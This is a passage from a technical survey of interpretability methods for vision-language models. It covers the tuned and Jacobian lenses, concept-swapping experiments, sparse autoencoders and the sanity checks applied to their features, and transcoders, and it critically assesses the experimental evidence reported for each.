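The choice of layer made almost no difference in *VisLens*. Reading the connector's output, before the first layer of the language model, found 56.7% of the small objects, and reading layer 22 found 57.0%. *VisLens* concludes that the information needed to locate objects is there from the start, which fits the early readings from LatentLens and the transcription heads. It also describes the trained lens as a change of coordinates that adds no knowledge. That claim is harder to accept, because an MLP trained to predict the final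 reading may learn some of the recognition that the language model's layers would otherwise perform. A good reading from a trained lens shows only that the word can be predicted from the state, not that the state already expresses it. The comparison of layers also leaves out the plain logit lens at early layers, so it doesn't show how much the training contributes.

Some targets never decode to the right word. Around a broom, the trained lens gave "branches", "trees", "leaves" and "shovel". Around a person near a building, it gave "trees", "foliage" and "motion". The final layer gave similar words in both cases, so a lens that imitated it better wouldn't have helped. Charts and diagrams are also difficult, since one patch may hold only a digit or part of an arrow.

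### Measuring a state's effect on later words

Neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens measures how a visual token's state affects later text positions. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for text models in July 2026, takes these effects into account.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a small change in the state at position *p* after layer *l* would change the final-layer state at position *q*. The J-lens adds up these matrices over the final positions and averages them over starting positions and many prompts:

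*J*(*l*) = average over prompts and *p* of Σ ∂*h*_q(final) / ∂*h*ₚ(*l*), summed over *q* ≥ *p*

The reading is then

softmax( *W* · norm(*J*(*l*) · *h*) )

The J-lens replaces the later layers with their average linear effect, *J*(*l*). If *J*(*l*) is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the ordinary logit lens. The researcher calculates *J*(*l*) from the model's own derivatives, whereas the tuned lens is trained to imitate an output.

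Huang and Wang (2026) adapted it to VLMs in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. The title refers to a theory of consciousness from brain science, and they don't claim that the models are conscious. Because image tokens are so numerous that they would dominate an ordinary average over positions, Huang and Wang average separately over image, text and template tokens and give each group equal weight. They also count only effects on text positions, which excludes the meaningless outputs at visual positions that a tuned lens has to imitate. A second version traces derivatives back through the connector into the image encoder, so it can also decode encoder states into the language model's vocabulary.

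Common words still rank too high. For almost every picture, the top entries at the visual tokens included "photo", "image" and a pair of asterisks. Huang and Wang therefore average the states from a set of ordinary photographs and subtract that average before decoding, as in the two-number example. For a picture of a bicycle, this moves "bicycle" much higher in the ranking.

They also use several vocabulary entries to represent a concept instead of one. When Qwen3-VL-8B was shown a Canadian flag, the reading of its state just before the answer had "Canada" first, the Chinese word for Canada third and "Canadian" seventh. When they rebuilt the state from a small set of word directions, "maple" had one of the five largest weights, although it ranked only 116th in the reading and so would be missing from a top-ten list. This isn't a hard test of the new method, however, because the reading came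 from layer 32 of 36 at a text position, where a plain logit lens usually works well.

### Whether changing the direction changes the answer

A word's J-lens direction at layer *l* is *J*(*l*)ᵀ · *u*, where *u* is the word's row of the unembedding matrix. Moving a state along this direction raises the word's J-lens score, before normalisation, more than an equally small move in any other direction. A researcher can therefore swap one concept for another inside the model and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

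Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran this test on Gemma-3-4B with text-only prompts. In a prompt asking for the capital of France, they took the state at "France", removed its component along the "France" direction, and added twice as much along the "Japan" direction. The swap counted as a success if the model answered "Tokyo". To set an upper limit, they copied the whole state from a prompt that named Japan.

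| Task | J-lens swap, best layer | Random direction | Whole state copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to its opposite | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

At the layers where the J-lens swap worked best on the two factual tasks, the same swap with logit lens directions succeeded only 2% and 16% of the time. But adding the logit lens direction for "Tokyo" at the last position made the model write "Tokyo" in at least 90% of cases from layer 7 onwards, while the J-lens direction did not reach that rate until layer 28. In the middle layers the two directions for a word are nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8. A logit lens direction mostly sets the word the model writes at that position, while a J-lens direction changes what later positions take from that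 position.

The J-lens fails on opposites and translations even though copying the state shows that it contains the needed information. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A country's name has much the same effect in every sentence, but a word like "flat" has many senses, and their effects partly cancel out in the average. Among the words they tested, those with more dictionary senses did rank lower in early J-lens readings. The J-lens can therefore miss words with many senses, and it might also miss visual content whose effect depends heavily on the question.

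For images, Huang and Wang ask the same question about two pictures, such as a question about the capital with the flags of Canada and Australia. They choose a set of word directions for both countries. In the Canadian run, they replace the part of the state along those directions with the corresponding part from the Australian run and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer changes from "Ottawa" to "Canberra", the model must have used the country information to work out the capital.

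They report that such edits can redirect answers that take several steps of reasoning, in VLMs from several families, and that larger sets of directions generally have stronger effects. So the directions affect the model's answers as well as describing its state. The effect of set size is weaker evidence that the chosen words matter, because each added direction copies more of the Australian state, and a large enough set would copy all of it. To show that they matter, an edit needs to have a stronger effect than one that copies the same number of random directions.

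## Sparse autoencoders: splitting hidden states into features

Every lens outputs words, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) outputs a list of feature activations. Researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

The simplest way to look for concepts in a hidden state is to take its numbers, called neurons, one at a time and collect the images on which each is highest. These images rarely share one theme. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes a neuron in the image encoder CLIP that is active on objects as different as phones and rulers. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and a neuron with a single theme is called monosemantic.

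The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, at most 1,024 directions can be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If each image patch involves only a few concepts, a model can give every concept its own direction, and the small overlaps between directions cause little interference.

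For example, suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with "fur" in the direction (1, 0), "stripes" in (0, 1) and "tiger" in (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active on both fur and tigers, and the second on both stripes and tigers. So neither neuron represents a single concept, even though each concept has its own direction.

### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE tries to recover such directions from the hidden states alone. For a hidden state *h*, it computes

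*z* = ReLU( *E* · (*h* − *b*) )

*ĥ* = *D* · *z* + *b*

The encoder *E* turns the state *h* into a list of activations *z*, one per feature, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. This list is usually much longer than *h*. The decoder *D* holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results to give the reconstruction *ĥ*. The vector *b* is a learned offset.

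Reconstruction alone would not produce useful features, because a large dictionary can rebuild a state in many ways. The SAE also needs a rule that keeps most activations at zero. With an L1 penalty, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

where λ sets how heavily activations count against the reconstruction. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the *K* largest activations for each state and sets the rest to zero.

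With the three directions above and *b* at zero, the SAE can rebuild the state (1.2, 1.6) exactly as "tiger" at strength 2, or as "fur" at 1.2 plus "stripes" at 1.6. The L1 sum is 2 for "tiger" and 2.8 for the pair, so the penalty favours the single feature. TopK with *K* = 1 gives the same result. If the encoder takes the inner product of the state with each direction, the activations are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and TopK keeps only the 2.0. An L1 encoder has to learn weights that bring the two smaller activations down to zero.

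L1 also shrinks the activations it keeps. With λ = 0.4, the lowest loss for the tiger feature comes at strength 1.8 instead of 2, so the reconstruction is slightly too short. TopK avoids this, but it allows a patch of blank sky as many features as a patch of crowded shelf. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number of features per state across a batch.

Sparsity favors a single "tiger" feature over separate features for fur and stripes because fewer features are then active, but this doesn't show that the model represents tigers as a single concept. Whether the dictionary contains a tiger direction depends on how often fur and stripes occur together in the training images and on how many features the dictionary can hold.

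A Matryoshka SAE reduces this dependence on size by training nested dictionaries together. The first few features must reconstruct the hidden state on their own, and so must each larger group that contains them. This pushes general concepts into the early features and leaves details for the later ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, object that every level reuses the early features, so an error in one carries over into the finer levels. They instead train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which works because each direction has the same number of dimensions as a hidden state. Features for "truck" and "jeep" can then share a higher-level feature for vehicles.

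### Three places to put an SAE

Pach and colleagues trained an SAE on the image encoder. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues of the GQA experiments) trained one on the language model inside a VLM in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2025). In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues applied an SAE that someone else had trained on text.

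| | Image encoder | Language model, new SAE | Language model, existing text SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study | Pach and colleagues | Zhang, Shen and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues |
| Model | CLIP ViT-L/14-336px | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Gemma-2-2B with CLIP |
| Layers | 11, 17, 22, 23 and the output | 25 of 32 | all 26 |
| SAE training data | ImageNet photographs | about 779,000 samples used to tune the VLM | text |
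| Features | 1 to 64 times the length of the state | 131,072 | those of the text SAE |
| Active features per state | about 20 | 256 | not fixed |
| Source of the names | people looking at images | a larger VLM | existing labels from text |

Features of the image encoder describe the picture before any text is involved, and the connector or the language model may later discard what they represent. Features inside the language model are closer to the output and can be active on both words and images. A text SAE's features are already labeled, but it has a feature for visual content only if that content resembles something the language model represents when processing text.

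### On the image encoder

To compare features without inspecting thousands of them by hand, Pach and colleagues defined a monosemanticity score. They ran a feature over a large set of images and rescaled its activations to run from 0 to 1, which gives each image *n* a weight *w*ₙ. They measured the similarity *s*ₙₘ of every two images with the image encoder DINOv2. The score is the weighted average

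Σ *w*ₙ*w*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *w*ₙ*w*ₘ

over all pairs of different images. It approaches 1 if the images that activate the feature all look alike. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A feature active on a few images could then never score near 1, so the reported scores must come from the weighted average that the text describes.)

At CLIP's output, the original neurons all scored about 0.01. The best feature of a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.82 when the SAE had as many features as neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The mean score was much lower, at 0.16 for the smallest of these SAEs. It peaked at 0.23 with four times as many features as neurons and fell to 0.13 for the widest SAE.

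Sparser SAEs scored higher but reconstructed the hidden states less accurately. With one active feature per image, the mean score was 0.37 and the reconstruction captured 31% of the variance in the states. With 50 active features, the mean score was 0.07 and the reconstruction captured 75%. Pach and colleagues used 20 active features, which captured 67%.

The comparison with the original neurons is only partly informative because SAE features are zero on most images, which by itself lets them score higher. The neurons all score almost exactly 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 at the output. An ordinary neuron is active to some degree on every image, so after rescaling, most images keep a middling weight and the score is close to the average similarity of two random photographs. A neuron could therefore score 0.01 even if its top images were very similar. With CLIP instead of DINOv2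 measuring similarity, the output neurons averaged 0.48 and the Matryoshka features 0.54 to 0.62.

Pach and colleagues also checked the score against human judgement. They showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons or features, and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs with three answers each, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is therefore good at separating very clean features from very mixed ones, but not at ranking features with similar scores.

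These scores describe CLIP's classification token, a single vector that summarises the whole image, but LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens come from the patches. To steer LLaVA-1.5, Pach and colleagues therefore trained another SAE on patch vectors from layer 22, with 64 features for every neuron. They inserted it between the encoder and the connector, set one feature to a chosen value at every patch, and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged language model.

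When asked for a short love poem about a blank white image, LLaVA began to describe the attributes of pencils as a "pencil" feature was raised, and eventually wrote about nothing else. Negative values suppressed a feature's concept. Given a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, the model first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

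For a broader test, they asked LLaVA to describe a white image in one word while setting each of 1,000 features, one at a time, to 100. They used CLIP's image-text similarity to measure how well each word matched the feature's top images. The average rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259 with it. Random pairs of ImageNet photographs and class names averaged 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the gain from steering was about half the gap between random and correct pairs. The average doesn't show how many of the 1,000 features worked, and a minority with strong effects could account for most of the gain.

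### Inside the language model

Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained their SAE on the states after layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, using the same mixture of images and text that had trained the VLM. Doubling the dictionary to 262,144 features did not lower the loss. No one could label even the smaller dictionary by hand, so they automated the naming:

1. Run 46,684 images through the model and store the activations at the 576 base visual tokens of each.
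2. For each feature, take the five images with the highest average activation.
3. Black out every patch except those where the feature is most active.
4. Ask a larger VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, what the visible regions have in common. It may answer that it can't find a pattern.

One feature was named "French fries" and another "railway tracks". To test a name, the researchers gave it to a segmentation model, which outlined everything in the image that matched it. They compared the outline with the area where the feature was active, using intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. Over 5,000 features, the mean IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random images. Names for materials scored highest, at 0.39, and names for colours lowest, at 0.10.

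The baseline of 0.005 is easy to beat because a feature is probably inactive on most random images, which leaves no area to overlap. Direct judgements of the names are more useful. GPT-4o accepted 89% of 600 names as consistent with the highlighted regions. Human judges accepted 75% of a smaller sample of 60, with much lower rates for object parts and colours (60% each) than for materials (95%). GPT-4o accepted 92% of the colour names, so automatic judging may be too lenient for the features that are hardest to describe.

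The researchers also trained three smaller SAEs at different depths and examined 100 features. The mean IoU was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32. The feature names fit best at the final layer, where the states at visual tokens can no longer affect the answer.

To test whether a feature influences the model's output, Zhang, Shen and colleagues clamped it, fixing its activation at a chosen value while the model ran. They clamped features at every position, including text, and passed the SAE's reconstruction on to the next layer. When they showed the model cheerful emojis and asked how it felt, its normal response was that it was an AI without feelings. Clamping a "happy" feature to 50 changed the response to "happiness". Clamping another feature, for which the images that activate it most strongly show people eating, turned a story about Alice and Bob into one about greed.

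Most features had no such effect. On a white image, clamping changed the model's description for only 11 of 100 object features. The late layer may be part of the reason, since in the knockout experiments LLaVA-1.5-7B had moved most of the information for a description out of the visual tokens by layer 20. But this clamp also changed the text positions directly, so the layer can't fully explain the result. The clamped value may have been too small for some features, and others may represent objects in a form that the remaining layers don't turn into words.

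Features can also help to trace an error. Shown a map without Bolivia on it, LLaVA-NeXT answered yes when asked whether, according to the image, Bolivia covers part of the Amazon Basin. Let *d* be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The influence of a feature at one token is the change in *d* when the researcher sets that feature to zero there. Running the model once for every feature and token would take far too long, so Zhang, Shen and colleagues used the linear estimate

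change in *d* ≈ (∂*d* / ∂*z*) × (new activation − old activation)

which they can compute for all features at once. On the image, the most influential features were active on country names and the map legend. In the question, they were active mainly on the word "Bolivia". The researchers conclude that the model looked in the right places but answered from what it already knew about Bolivia.

They then clamped a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs, hoping to direct the model towards text in the image, and the model no longer answered yes. Clamping a feature for "Los" on traffic signs had the same effect. This is weak support for the diagnosis, because they searched for features that would fix this one question and don't report whether clamping unrelated features also disrupted the answer.

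### Reusing an SAE trained on text

An SAE is trained on one model's hidden states, so tuning the language model on images could make an existing text SAE unreliable. Venhoff and colleagues prevented this by keeping CLIP and Gemma-2-2B fixed and training only a linear connector between them. The resulting VLM answers about 40% of GQA questions correctly, compared with 62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The SAEs still don't match the language model exactly, because they come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the base version of Gemma-2-2B, while the VLM uses the instruction-tuned version.

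They applied each layer's SAE to the visual tokens and measured the reconstruction error and the share of active features. For comparison, they fed the model the same information as text. They also removed features active on more than 5% of images or 0.5% of the text, took the three most active remaining features for each image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three text-based labels clearly matched something in the picture.

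In the early layers, the text SAEs reconstructed visual tokens poorly, needed many features, and rarely gave a fitting label. All three measures stabilized around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the model gradually maps visual states onto its language features, finishing in the middle-to-late layers.

Their measurements also have another possible explanation. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens already resemble middle-layer text states when they enter a language model, and then change fairly little. If that also holds here, an early SAE does badly on visual tokens because it was fitted to early text states, and the later SAEs do better because they were fitted to text states that are more like the visual tokens. Applying the layer-18 SAE to visual tokens from layer 1 would help to decide between the two explanations.

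Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late match in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B but none in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the reconstruction error at visual tokens stayed high in every layer. They think LLaMA's internal space is harder for a connector to target. But each language model has its own SAEs, which could also explain the difference.

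VISTA trains the connector to produce visual tokens that a text SAE can reconstruct. It adds the SAE's reconstruction error on the visual tokens, averaged over selected layers, to the usual next-word loss. With DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the share of images with a matching label roughly tripled, and LLaMA reached similar levels. The added term measures only reconstruction, so it did not guarantee better labels. But VISTA changes the model to suit the interpretability tool, as training on logit lens maps does, so its labels show what this connector produces rather than what an ordinary VLM contains.

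The labels also depend on the encoder. For features that named an object in the picture, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the visual token on which the feature was most active lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 93% of cases with DINOv2, 70% with I-JEPA (another encoder trained without captions) and only 20% with CLIP. A "cat" feature in the CLIP version might be most active on a patch of background. The test covers only one token per feature, so it doesn't show that CLIP's other tokens are equally misplaced. Neo and colleagues' ablations suggest that in LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, most of the information about an object stays in tokens close to it.

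Kravets and colleagues then edited single objects. To remove a cat, they subtracted the text SAE's "cat" direction from the visual tokens inside the cat's box, and to replace it with a dog, they added the "dog" direction there. A language model scored the new descriptions of 100 COCO photographs: 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description now included invented details, and 2 if it worked and the rest of the description stayed accurate.

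| Direction from | Image encoder | Mean score, removal | Mean score, replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE of Pach and colleagues, all patches | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| SAE trained on CLIP patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text SAE, with VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Text SAE, ordinary connector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text SAE, with VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |

Kravets and colleagues report gains of 35% and 47% over the best methods that steer the image encoder. But those methods use CLIP, and the new method does worse than both when it uses CLIP too, so the comparison doesn't show that text features are better for steering than visual ones. The two DINOv2 rows are better evidence because they differ only in how the connector was trained. They show that a text direction can edit an object in the picture once training has aligned the visual tokens with the text SAE.

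The scores also show a side effect of the steering method used by Pach and colleagues. It removed the object from the description in 95 of the 100 photographs, but in 84 of those the new description also included things that weren't in the picture. Changing a feature at every patch affects more than the object. Removing an object locally can also make the model describe things that aren't there. When Kravets and colleagues removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there instead.

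### How features get their names

Researchers usually name a feature by looking for what the images that activate it most strongly have in common, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues did. This shows what occurs together with the feature, which may not be what the feature represents. If a feature is active on branches and most photographs of branches in the collection include a bird, the feature may well be named "bird". The method also can't name a feature whose subject is missing from the collection, and it ignores weaker activations, which may follow a different pattern.

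*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* tests an alternative that needs no image collection. The researchers gave the VLM a white image, added one feature's direction to the encoder's states at every position, and asked the language model what it saw. They also tried a hybrid, adding the direction while showing the model the top images. They tested the methods on SAEs with 8,192 features, trained on the middle encoder layers of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B.

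To score a name, they had an image generator make pictures from it and measured how often these pictures activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph. A useless name would score about 0.5. They also looked for confusions between background and animal in the names of the 300 features on which the two basic methods differed most in IoU. In the table, "masks" means that the VLM received only the active patches, and "heatmaps" means that it received the whole image with those patches highlighted.

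| Naming method | Score, Gemma 3 | Score, InternVL3 | Background by steering but animal by this method, Gemma 3 / InternVL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0 / 0 |
| Top images, masks | 0.723 | 0.768 | 23 / 19 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 | 125 / 125 |
| Hybrid, masks | 0.788 | 0.823 | 12 / 13 |
| Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.833 | 116 / 117 |

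Steering alone gives the weakest names by this score, although it matches the other methods on IoU. It did better than random directions of the same length, so the names depend on the feature. The names also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, so a poor name may be due to the language model rather than the feature. Steering also can't name a feature that the language model doesn't put into words.

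The last column favours steering by design, since it counts only cases where steering named a background, and the 300 features are an extreme sample. Even so, the large gap between masks and heatmaps shows that hiding the surroundings removes most of the confusion. The hybrid with masks scores about as well as or better than plain top images with heatmaps, and confuses far fewer backgrounds with animals.

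Each of the two basic methods can also serve as a check on the other. Names from top images scored higher on the generated-picture test when steering had independently produced a similar name. The two names can differ and both be right, because top images show what activates a feature and steering shows what the feature does to the output. For example, a full description of the feature for people eating that made LLaVA-NeXT write about greed should mention both eating and greed.

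For the Gemma 3 SAE, the researchers kept the best of the three names for each feature, then discarded names that fell below the minimum scores on IoU and on generated pictures. This left names for about 5,000 of the 7,690 features that were ever active. The other third may represent something hard to put into words or nothing coherent, and these tests can't distinguish the two.

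## Whether sparse autoencoder features belong to the model

An SAE is trained to reconstruct hidden states from a few active features. The training objective doesn't measure how the model's later layers use those states, so an SAE can learn a "tiger" feature even if the model computes with fur and stripes separately.

A sparse autoencoder feature belongs to the model if later layers respond to its direction as a unit. It may instead be just one of many ways to describe the same state. If the model does compute with the feature, it should perform better than a random direction and reappear in a second training run, and removing it should change the output in a way that matches its name. Researchers have also asked whether a feature for a concept is active on both pictures and words. Failing that test would be weaker evidence against the feature, since a model could store the two separately.

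### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each state by adding about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features per state, to match the data.

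Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions that produced the data. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, which is closer to real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

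Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real model, so for Gemma-2-2B the researchers compared trained SAEs with ones that had random parts. In a frozen-decoder SAE, the feature directions stay random while the encoder learns when to activate them. A frozen-encoder SAE has random activation patterns but learns the directions and thresholds. In a soft-frozen SAE, the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

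They used two main tests besides reconstruction. Probing picks the feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, and checks how well it predicts that property (guessing gives 0.50). Causal editing swaps feature activations to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone, such as the language people speak there. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with 160 active features:

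| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to match the spread of real states | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

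Across three layers in two text models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two were equal. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they summarize the results using the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them.

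The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. If a direction has cosine 0.8 with its random start *r*, it can be written as

0.8 · *r* + 0.6 · *t*

where *t* is any direction perpendicular to *r*. Training is free to choose *t*, so a soft-frozen feature can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real concept. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal, and its good scores on editing and on automatic naming (0.88, against 0.90 for the trained SAE) say little about random features.

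The frozen decoder is the cleaner baseline, and the trained SAE beats it on every measure in the table, but the small gap in probing is still a problem. A dictionary of 73,728 features will contain some that correlate with almost any property by chance, so a researcher who searches it for a "sentiment" feature will probably find one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and that is about as much as the results support.

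All these numbers come from text-only models. For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared pretrained SAEs on four layers of CLIP with untrained SAEs by looking at the photographs that activated their rarer features. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme, while many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The experiments that named features by steering on a white image provide somewhat better evidence, because trained features did better than random directions of the same length. Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity scores lack such a control. A frozen-decoder SAE with the same number of active features would show how much of the improvement over CLIP's neurons comes from sparsity alone.

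### Training the SAE again

If features belong to the model, two SAEs trained on the same hidden states should find the same ones. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this on SigLIP2, an encoder that maps images and captions into one space. They trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each, differing only in their random starting values. For each pair of SAEs, they matched the features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. The matched features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.16.

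But the 512 features with the highest average activation accounted for about 99% of all activation, and their similarity between runs was 0.92. Much the same set of strong features also appeared when the researchers changed the mix of images and captions in the training data, so those features don't simply reflect that mix.

This is the best defence of SAEs on this point, and it applies to a model that takes images. But it holds mainly for common features, and researchers often want the rare ones. A feature for one breed of dog contributes little to total activation because most pictures don't contain that breed. The 512 stable features alone would account for most of the average of 0.16, so the other 3,584 must hardly match. On the artificial data, SAEs also recovered common directions and missed rare ones.

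More training data makes features more consistent between SAEs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million hidden states from text models and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They matched features by encoder weights and, separately, by decoder directions. In the table, "same partner" means that both methods matched a feature to the same feature in the larger run, and "shared" means that both cosine similarities were also above 0.7.

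| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Training states | Same partner | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Having the same partner doesn't mean much by itself. In one matched pair with low similarity, the feature from the small run was active on the word "average", while its partner was active on mathematical formatting. The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million states rebuilt the hidden states almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, so two SAEs can work about equally well while sharing fewer than half of their features.

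Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, so their figures don't show how well two full-sized runs would agree. The agreement may also be inflated if both runs began from the same random values. In two of their three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely in dictionaries this large without a shared start.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite work that partly defends SAEs. Features that change from run to run seem to cluster in small groups, and each group spans much the same space every time. The model may then use that space without relying on any particular division of it into features. This would support claims about a group of features, but not about a single feature that a researcher has named and wants to steer.

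### Removing a feature

A feature that appears in every run could still make no difference to the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features tied to a single word, because for these it is clear which output should change. Wherever such a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the hidden state,

*h* − *z* · *d*

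where *z* is the activation and *d* the direction, and recorded the change in the word's logit. They compared this with the effect of removing other features of similar strength. The tests covered 208 combinations of layer and SAE in five models, with text input only.

Removing the word's own feature lowered its logit significantly more in 178 of the 208 cases. The researchers had picked features that point along the word's embedding, so removing any direction close to the embedding might lower the logit. In a follow-up test against features equally well aligned with the embedding, the effect held in eight of nine cases.

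The effects are mostly small. For nouns such as the names of objects, which made up about half of the features, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the word's odds relative to any other word by about 6%. For numbers and digits, the logit fell by 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%. Most of these features contribute to a word's score, but very few are likely to be necessary for the model to produce the word.

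The effect of removing features also depends on who trained the SAE. On Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope SAEs and in 18 of 25 layers with a set of BatchTopK SAEs. After a removal, the word kept roughly its old rank at that layer in 91% of cases with GemmaScope and 68% with the BatchTopK SAEs. Cho and colleagues report an even higher figure, 96–98%, with LlamaScope SAEs, but those belong to different language models, which could explain some of the difference.

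If a feature were a unit of the model, its importance shouldn't depend on the SAE. A defender could plausibly reply that one SAE represents a word with a single feature while another spreads it over several, so removing one feature takes away more in the first case. A researcher could check this by removing the whole group. But if the reply is right, the individual feature still isn't a fixed unit of the model.

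Most of the causal evidence for VLMs comes from steering, which shows that a direction can change the output but not that the model normally relies on that direction.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes a state at one point in the model. A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input of an MLP sublayer and learns to predict that sublayer's output. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation. Each feature has a condition that activates it and a direction it adds to the predicted output.

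Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained both kinds of network on every layer of Gemma 3-4B. They placed the SAEs on the MLP outputs to make the comparison fair. Each network had 40,960 features, with 64 active at a time, and left about 5% of the variance unexplained. To find the image patches behind a word in a caption, they gave each feature the score

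activation × (feature direction · gradient of the word's logit)

and added up the scores of all features at a patch. They then removed the ten patches with the highest totals. In their examples, the patches chosen by transcoders lay more often on the object, and removing them lowered the word's probability more than removing the patches chosen by SAEs. The main text supports this with example images and gives no averages.

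This experiment says less about individual features than it seems to. The gradient is the same for every feature at a given position and layer, so adding up the scores gives

(*z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …) · gradient = (reconstruction − offset) · gradient

The total depends only on the reconstruction and the learned offset, no matter how the network divides the output into features. Two networks that rebuild the MLP output equally well should highlight nearly the same patches. Any difference must come from their errors, their offsets, or a step in the calculation that the formula leaves out.

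As a control, the researchers paired unrelated images with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" and again removed the patches that the transcoders ranked highest. The answers barely changed, but removing any other patches would presumably have had no effect either, because these questions don't need the image. The researchers got more useful evidence by tracing links between features from layer to layer, where they found hardly any connection between the image and the answer.

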